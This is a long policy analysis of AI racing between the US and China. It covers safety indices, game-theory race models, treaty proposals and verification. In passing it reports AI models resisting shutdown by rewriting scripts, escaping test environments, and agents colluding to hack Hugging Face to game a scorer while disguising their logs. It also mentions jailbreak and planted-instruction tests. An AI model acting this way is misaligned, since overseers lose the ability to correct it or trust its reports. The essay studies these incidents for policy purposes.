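The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. Meta was fourth. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese, came next, ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which all failed.

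The leading American companies therefore did better than the Chinese ones, but an American company also failed. The right value of h0 depends on which American company is likely to be first. The index supports an h0 below f if that company is Anthropic or OpenAI, but not if it is xAI. The part of the index closest to loss of control is existential safety, which covers each company's plans for controlling systems that could threaten humanity. The experts gave no company a grade above C− in this category, and most got a D or worse.

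Publishing more helps a company get a better grade of this kind. The experts gave credit for safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and outside audits, and eWeek points out that the scores aren't a certification of how safely any model performs. Chinese companies publish less, so they may look worse than they are. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the American government's tests of the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, which the testers ran on their own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when they ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese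 models, but much more often than American ones. It resisted hijacking by planted instructions better than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American models.

These results show a real gap in protection against misuse, but some of it comes from how developers distribute the models. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from attackers, who can download the model without filters and remove its refusals too, but less fair for judging how much care Z.ai takes.

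UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. American safeguards are better but still not secure. UK AISI tested leading models over two years for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found weaknesses in every model's safeguards.

Evidence on loss of control is thinner and shows less of a difference between countries. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite the shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute,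 though it didn't try to attack outside companies. American models have also tried to interfere with their own shutdown and broken out of test environments. One headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, from May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### Promises on both sides

Chinese developers had a poor record of making and keeping safety commitments. Most Western companies signed the international commitments of 2024, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only one Chinese frontier developer among the signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

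Chinese developers changed their behaviour in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the changes, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for putting a model online and for releasing its weights.

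The companies made some of these changes after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical systems. This fits what people at China's main AI conference told the Asia Society. According to its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as their own research priority. How safe their systems are may therefore depend on what Beijing asks for, and regulators there still concentrate on politically sensitive content. But if Beijing came to fear loss of control over AI, the same compliance could lower f quickly.

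The Future of Life Institute found that American companies, meanwhile, have weakened their safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Overall, the published evidence supports a higher f than h0 for misuse, though the gap is narrowing. It does not show a clear difference for loss of control. Stein-Perlman's impression in 2023 that American companies were a lot safer fits the evidence on misuse better than the evidence on loss of control.

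### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence about h0 comes from OpenAI, which ranked second in the safety index and got the top grade for risk assessment. The experts based these ratings on evidence up to 3 June 2026. On 8 July, OpenAI started a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Over the next five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

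OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, the investigators found that agents had also disguised parts of the record of their own actions on a small scale. The reasoning the investigators read was about fooling the scorer, not people.

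According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an unreleased research prototype was mainly responsible for the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since monitored its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely.

Nobody died in the attack and the agents weren't trying to take over anything, so it differs in kind from the worst outcome. It shows that a leading company failed to keep its agents isolated, and that hundreds of agents can organise around a goal their developer never set. That should raise most people's estimate of h0. But it should also raise their estimate of f, because the cause was a common training method rather than something specific to OpenAI or America. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After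 Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

If both estimates rise equally, domestic rules look better. Suppose the attack persuades someone to double the risk of loss of control in the table, from 0.12 to 0.24 for both kinds of developer, and to expect rules to remove the same share of it as before. The rules then reduce the risk by 0.10 instead of 0.05, while a foreign developer is still only 0.05 more dangerous than an unregulated domestic one. The rules would do net harm only if they reduced the country's chance of being first by more than two thirds, compared with more than half under the original estimates. This holds only for rules that cover internal testing.

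The incident favours American developers in one respect. OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises for six days in total and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, though it could remove non-public information from what they published. Other developers can learn from the result. Outsiders might learn nothing from a comparable failure in a more secretive company or country.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

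Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that the country of the first developer matters. Its main concern is power. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and those people can hesitate or refuse. AI could do the work instead. Anthropic also argues that the Chinese army could put a new ability into use within weeks, such as controlling swarms of drones or finding flaws in an enemy's software. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

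Anthropic also cites safety as a reason for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025.

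The argument about power is the stronger of the two. It would hold even if Chinese engineers were careful and every developer solved the problem of control. But it assumes that elected governments would restrain whoever held such power at home, which becomes less certain once AI can replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

The argument about safety is weaker because much of the pressure comes from inside the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart. Doubling the lead over China would not ease that pressure, but it would give the US government less reason to fear falling behind because of its own rules.

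A government that pursues a lead can also raise the risk for everyone. If it lets its companies cut safety work to go faster, h0 rises. If it holds its rival back instead, the rival may cut safety work to keep up. Several people at the Chinese conference told the Asia Society that American chip controls leave their laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so, but a developer short of chips does have to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. A government that believes its rival is trying to gain permanent dominance also has more reason to take risks to prevent it.

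### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this tension mathematically. Each of several teams has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

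A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ. Cutting corners isn't worthwhile if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to:

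s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the follower into overtaking it. So it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. A longer lead makes the leader safer and more enmity makes it less safe.

Suppose that complete safety takes 12 months longer than no precautions. An eight-month lead is then a Δ of two thirds, and a two-month lead is a Δ of one sixth. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider regulation, but their payoffs also imply what would happen if a law required only the leader to take full precautions.

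| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk if a law requires full precautions from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 months | 1 | 0.17 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% | 17% |

In the top row, an unregulated leader spends exactly eight months on safety, which is its whole lead. If the law makes it spend 12 months, a hostile follower can win by spending just under four months on safety, and the risk doubles. The objection that rivals will take the lead is right in this case.

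If the enmity were half as strong, the same law would do no harm. The follower could still win by taking a third of the precautions, but it would rather see its rival succeed safely than take a one-in-three chance of succeeding safely itself.

More surprisingly, the lower rows show that when the lead is only two months, the law makes the country lose first place but still reduces the risk of disaster. A follower that has to make up only two months can spend nearly ten months on safety, and it has no reason to cut that time further, because the regulated leader can't respond by going faster. The earlier formula can't produce this result because it treats f as fixed, whereas in this model f falls when the leader's country regulates.

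A country that considered the rival's success a disaster would gain nothing from this, however safe the rival was. The result also assumes that the follower is as good at safety as the leader and equally anxious to avoid a disaster. If the follower's precautions were half as effective, the 17 per cent figure would be closer to 60. An agreement that made both teams take full precautions would reduce the risk to zero in every row, and the leader would still win.

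### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know every team's capability, only their own, or nobody's. Their formulas can be applied to two teams with an enmity of 1, where each team's capability falls anywhere between zero and twice the capability a team gives up to be fully safe. The risk of disaster is then zero if the teams know neither capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

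A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and it bears the extra danger whenever it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever its closest rival is near, however strong both are. Adding teams makes a close rival more likely, so the risk in this last case rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

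Full information can nevertheless be safer than private information when enmity is low and precautions set a developer back a lot relative to differences in capability. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, which can prevent the agreements that would remove the danger. Developers today know a good deal about one another's released models, from public tests and from using them, but much less about what each has not released. Their situation is somewhere between full and private information.

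### What later models change

In the 2013 model, each actor makes a single choice and cannot revise it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing over many periods. Each state's knowledge grows partly by luck, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a safer but weaker version of the technology, or use a stronger version that is more likely to harm both states.

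In this model, a longer lead isn't always safer. A follower that is far behind gives up, because it couldn't win even by taking risks. A follower that is only moderately hostile also holds back. But a hostile follower that is fairly close takes risks because it can't win otherwise, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner.

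That makes Anthropic's target harder to assess. A two-year lead might make everyone safer by persuading Chinese developers that they can't win by taking risks, but a one-year lead might leave them in the position of that runner. The model doesn't measure leads in units of time, so it can't be used to tell which is true. In this model, as in the earlier one, enmity never reduces the risk of disaster and often increases it.

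Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. If a new technique halves the danger of a powerful system, a state that was waiting may decide to use it. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. This point comes sooner between bitter enemies, because they were already willing to use dangerous versions. So when an American company gives its safety methods to Chinese developers, f should fall by less than the methods alone would reduce it, and at worst could rise.

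Both models treat a country as one team with one aim, which neither the United States nor China is. They also end with the first success or disaster, though Gan's 2026 model can instead let the follower continue.

### What a first developer can do before others follow

The danger that followers still pose (m in the formula) depends partly on what the first developer does in the months before someone else matches its system. The best-tested use of that time is to repair what a later system could attack.

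In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers who get a weaker model six months later can't exploit flaws that have already been repaired. But this protection depends on defenders getting access early, having enough staff to check what the model finds, and persuading users to install the repairs. Browsers update themselves within days, while hospitals and water companies can run old software for years.

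Open-weight models can already attack the weakest targets. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on an entire company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The security company CrowdStrike says hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson.

Some people think open-weight models help defenders enough to make up for this, which is plausible for hacking but much less plausible for biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in favour of such models from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies. Supporters argue that criminals will get the models anyway, so honest people should have them too. In hacking, a small company that could never get early access to Mythos Preview can check its own software with Kimi. But someone defending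 against a biological weapon with the same model as the attacker still has to develop and distribute a vaccine, and even the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.

Followers can also lower m themselves. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability past its current limit, and DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest open and closed models already available before deciding whether to publish it. Because these standards are relative, once one developer has published a dangerous ability, the others can say their own release adds little. Such policies may delay the spread of dangerous models, but they won't stop it unless nearly every developer holds back.

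To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, the first developer could use its system for safety research and share the results with its rivals. The rivals would have to adopt the methods, which is more likely if they are cheap and come with proof that they work. The first system would also have to be trustworthy. Agents that disguise their actions to fool a scorer might also report that a safety method works when it doesn't, so people would need to check the research without relying on the system's own account. Better computer security would also help, because an escaped AI system would need to exploit many of the same weaknesses as a human hacker.

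The surest way to make m small is to stop the followers. Chip controls can slow them, and an agreement could hold them to the same precautions as the first developer. Sabotage or military threats might stop them altogether, but only if the first developer's government had overwhelming superiority, which is the decisive power that people fear. A rival that expected to be stopped this way might also attack before the system was ready. Anthropic does not expect a lead to end the contest, and writes that calling it a race gives a false impression of a finish line.

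Defensive work alone probably leaves m well above zero. Using the invented risks for a foreign developer, suppose the first developer's efforts remove a quarter of the risk from loss of control and a third from misuse, and two thirds of the risk from decisive power disappears because somebody else already has the stronger system. The total risk then falls from 0.25 to 0.157, so m is about 0.63.

This matters most when a domestic developer is certain to be first. In the earlier example of that case, the international attempt is better only if m is above roughly 0.9. When m is 0.63, domestic rules gain about 0.042 and the international attempt gains about 0.032. The international attempt would need a one-in-four chance of success, instead of one in five, to match domestic rules.

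## Whether an international slowdown can be agreed and enforced

No group of governments has ever agreed to slow AI development, so there are no past cases from which to estimate q, the chance that states agree on a slowdown and keep to it. An estimate has to start from what the states would sign, whether signing would serve their interests, whether they could catch each other cheating, and how far their talks have got. Two proposals are detailed enough to examine this way. One would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks), possibly for decades. The other would let progress continue slowly under joint supervision.

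### A halt on large training runs

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. The two countries form an executive council, which acts only when both agree, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

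The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 calculations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, works under monitoring and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller training runs are unrestricted. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23. These limits are low compared with the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk only at 10^25, and with DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using the models they already have.

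To enforce the limit, the parties would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 calculations, so someone below the cluster limit couldn't easily break the training limit.

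Better algorithms would undermine limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, work that would have taken 16 chips four years would take them just over five months. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, a ban its drafters call regrettable but necessary.

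To detect cheating, the parties would track chip sales and electricity use, demand inspections of suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. They would also interview the people able to do banned research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, states that don't join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and might go on to disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues think these measures are necessary because an agreement that bound only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

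The drafters also admit that their design would become less adequate over time. It focuses on training because they wanted to halt development before anyone had built a dangerous system. Once a trained model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, inspectors also have to control how people run it, which is more intrusive. According to Amodei, that point was already closer by September 2026. The drafters say the political will for a halt doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages.

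### A slowdown with a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, called Plan A, in July 2026 as a fictional history of the years to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, gives a fuller account in *Introducing Plan A*, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the stages:

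1. The two countries declare their computing facilities and pause all new training, while existing models keep running.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
3. After long negotiations, companies resume training below a ceiling on ability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and the companies publish their research but keep their model weights secret.
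4. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and put those systems to work on safety in heavily guarded data centres.
5. They go on to superintelligence only when they are confident that they can trust it, which in the story happens around 2040.

Alexander reports that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In its plan, the group assumes that China hides the rest of its chips and uses them for a secret military project. It calculates that this project would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

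Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI. That assumption is harder to accept than the rest of the plan. The couple of years given by Scher and colleagues would be far too short for a slowdown meant to last until 2040, so Plan A depends on keeping chips away from any country that refuses its terms.

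Plan A and MIRI's researchers disagree mainly about how long a treaty would last and whether stronger AI would help with safety research. Plan A expects treaties to decay. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two, so Plan A proposes using the time under a treaty to build AI that can do safety research. MIRI's researchers reply that early systems of this kind may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem, and that relying on them is an irresponsible gamble.

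This disagreement matters for g, the risk that remains under an agreement that holds. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten years of a well-run slowdown, 50 per cent after ten years of harsh limits on computing power with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are guesses by someone who helped write the plan, and a future can fall short of great without a catastrophe. But if the risk of catastrophe fell from the invented baseline of 0.205 in proportion to the chance of falling short, g would be about 0.01 for the well-run slowdown and 0.13 for the harsh limits, compared with the 0.08 used in the earlier examples.

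### When pausing serves a state's own interest

The usual objection to a slowdown treaty is that each country would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a game between a leader and a follower, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Pausing removes that risk but makes a state less likely to win against a rival that races. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely.

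A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A loss of control costs both states C, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a paused rival is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale as Δ. If the rival pauses, pausing is a state's best reply when:

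C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · r − 1

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival races, the condition is:

C ≥ (0.85·W/0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · r − 1

Both thresholds rise with r, because a state that would probably lose a fair contest has the most to gain from cutting corners. The second threshold is always higher, because a state that pauses alone may lose the contest and still suffer its rival's catastrophe. For two bitter rivals (W = 1) with fairly good knowledge of the technology (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these outcomes for different values of C:

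| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause if each trusts the other | Both pause even without trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A race isn't inevitable, even between enemies. If the two sides are level and both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes this easier. When W is 0.7, the threshold for a pause based on trust falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because neither side can then be confident of winning by racing.

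Under these payoffs, both states always do better if both pause than if both race, since their chances of winning are the same and the danger is gone. A state that races against a paused rival gains only while the rival doesn't know. If verification let each state see the other's choice at once and respond in kind, neither would gain by cheating at any value of C. In the table's low-C cases, then, the pause fails as much because it can't be enforced as because the states worry too little about the danger.

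Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising, and cite polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. This is weak evidence of how the leaders who would sign an agreement see the danger. A poll in which 64 per cent of Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe doesn't show how a president weighs that danger against losing to China, and Trump has refused to slow down. Like the earlier race models, the model is also limited because it treats each country as one player and ends with the first superintelligence.

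### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeds. Both countries also have a reason to neglect safety, which makes loss of control more likely. If the United States wins anyway, a few officials or executives would hold power that courts and voters can't check, which may destroy the democracy that winning was meant to protect.

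On this argument, racing becomes more self-defeating as the prize becomes more valuable. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

Roussel's game leaves out the danger of war, so a larger W only makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a larger W also gives the loser a reason to fight, which should count against racing. Their argument is strongest against someone who holds both of their starting assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because the rival then has less reason to attack. Racing also remains rational in a trust dilemma for a government that expects its rival to race,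 so their argument gives a reason to want an agreement but doesn't explain how to reach one.

### How each side's view of the contest affects its willingness

In Roussel's game, the leader is the easier state to persuade because a mutual pause preserves its lead. A real agreement would probably not preserve it. Plan A's shared ceiling, for example, produces what Alexander calls "an enforced tie", which he thinks China would welcome because it is losing. The United States would give up its lead, which MIRI's researchers list among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

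The two sides might then fail to agree, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose each government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1, and that an agreement would remove all risk and divide a total value of 1 between them. The leader thinks a race carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and that it has an 85 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 ≈ 0.76 to the leader, so it refuses an equal share of 0.5.

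If the follower agreed with the leader about the odds, it would give itself a 15 per cent chance of winning, and racing would be worth only 0.09 to it. The two could still make an unequal deal, for example by letting the leader keep more of the chips. But if the follower thinks it will catch up and puts its chance at 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.33 to it. The two then need a combined 1.09 from a total of 1, so no agreement can satisfy both. If both believed that the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent, the leader would settle for 0.48 and the follower for 0.12, and both would prefer even an equal deal to racing.

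China may still hope to catch up with the United States in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought this complicated any talks on cooperation. In Plan A, China signs a treaty in 2029 because the American lead is large and growing and China no longer hopes to close it. Plan A predicts that a treaty would be harder to get if the United States lost its lead. But a long lead would also make the American government more confident, so the scenario depends on a president who fears the technology more than he values winning.

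### What inspectors could check

Verifying an agreement means checking that declared data centres do only what they are allowed to do and that there are no undeclared ones. Large sites are the easiest to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments would monitor computing power rather than data or algorithms because frontier training needs enormous computing power, and large clusters of chips are physical objects that are hard to conceal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Intelligence agencies can use satellites without the other side's consent, while inspectors need permission to enter and checks built into chips need rules about hardware.

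Outside researchers already do some of this monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses satellite images to follow the construction and operation of large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines such images with building permits and other local records. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that it covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Governments have better satellites, as well as customs records and spies, but they would be looking for sites whose owners wanted to hide them, in countries that publish fewer permits.

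Satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to build special-purpose monitoring hardware and install it in the data centres. Alexander estimates that the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years.

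That schedule describes what a well-funded programme might achieve, and most of the equipment it needs doesn't exist. The critic Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could be added to existing machines and would reveal only facts that both sides had agreed to disclose. It is a working paper, and its author wants criticism before anyone tries the system in a laboratory.

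Both treaties could start with a simpler check that chips are only running existing models, not training new ones. Even this distinction is less clear than it used to be, because much of today's training consists of running a model on hard problems. Inspectors would need to know whether anyone then used the results to change the model.

Friedman also disputes the claim that such a system needs no trust. Each government would have to trust the monitoring hardware, the people who settle disputes and the other government's first declaration of its chips. It would also have to believe that inspectors weren't using their visits to spy.

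### Algorithms and hidden sites

Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, because a new training method can fit in a short document or in somebody's head. MIRI's treaty bans the research, while Plan A would make it public. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the case for publication in its subtitle, that people could "learn what's scary and stop doing that". The cost is that a secret project can read the research too. One of Plan A's authors estimates the trade-off in *Five counterintuitive insights*:

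| Arrangement | Share of AI progress a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research but not model weights | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These estimates are rough, but no arrangement does well in both columns.

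Small sites are hard to find too. About 1,300 H100s could perform 10^25 calculations, ten times MIRI's limit, in six months. They would use roughly two megawatts of electricity, about as much as a medium-sized factory, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

A secret government project could be much larger. Plan A's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a round number for illustration, that would be 100,000 chips, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 calculations in a year, some 1,500 times MIRI's limit. Inspectors who account for 99.5 per cent of all chips may therefore still miss a dangerous project. The problem gets worse under Plan A as countries build more data centres, because the same percentage then amounts to more chips.

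### How much warning there would be

If a government expelled inspectors and took over its monitored data centres, the other side would know the same day. The time left to respond would depend on how many chips the violator controlled and how close its AI already was to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty leaves little time. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also be unable to use existing AI. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on strong monitoring and the parties' will to enforce the treaty.

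Secret cheating could go unnoticed for years, but on the AI Futures Project's figures, a project with 1.5 per cent of China's chips would need more than a decade to succeed, so discovery in its third year would leave ample time to respond. Theft of a model's weights would leave much less time. On Plan A's default path, AI goes from beating top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. A secret project that stole the weights of such an expert-beating model might therefore be two months from success on the day of the theft, and the owner might not notice for weeks. Guarding the permitted models may therefore matter more than finding the last hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force a response, at around 20 per cent.

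Warning that a country is breaking the agreement is useful only if another government acts on it. No court can compel the United States or China to comply, and sanctions often take years to work, when they work at all. A government with two months' notice would therefore have to choose between racing to build its own systems, sabotaging the other country's project and attacking it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

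In May 2024, the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva for their first formal talks on the risks of AI. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. That November, however, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

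Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be likely to trigger a warning. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents.

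The next session was due by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

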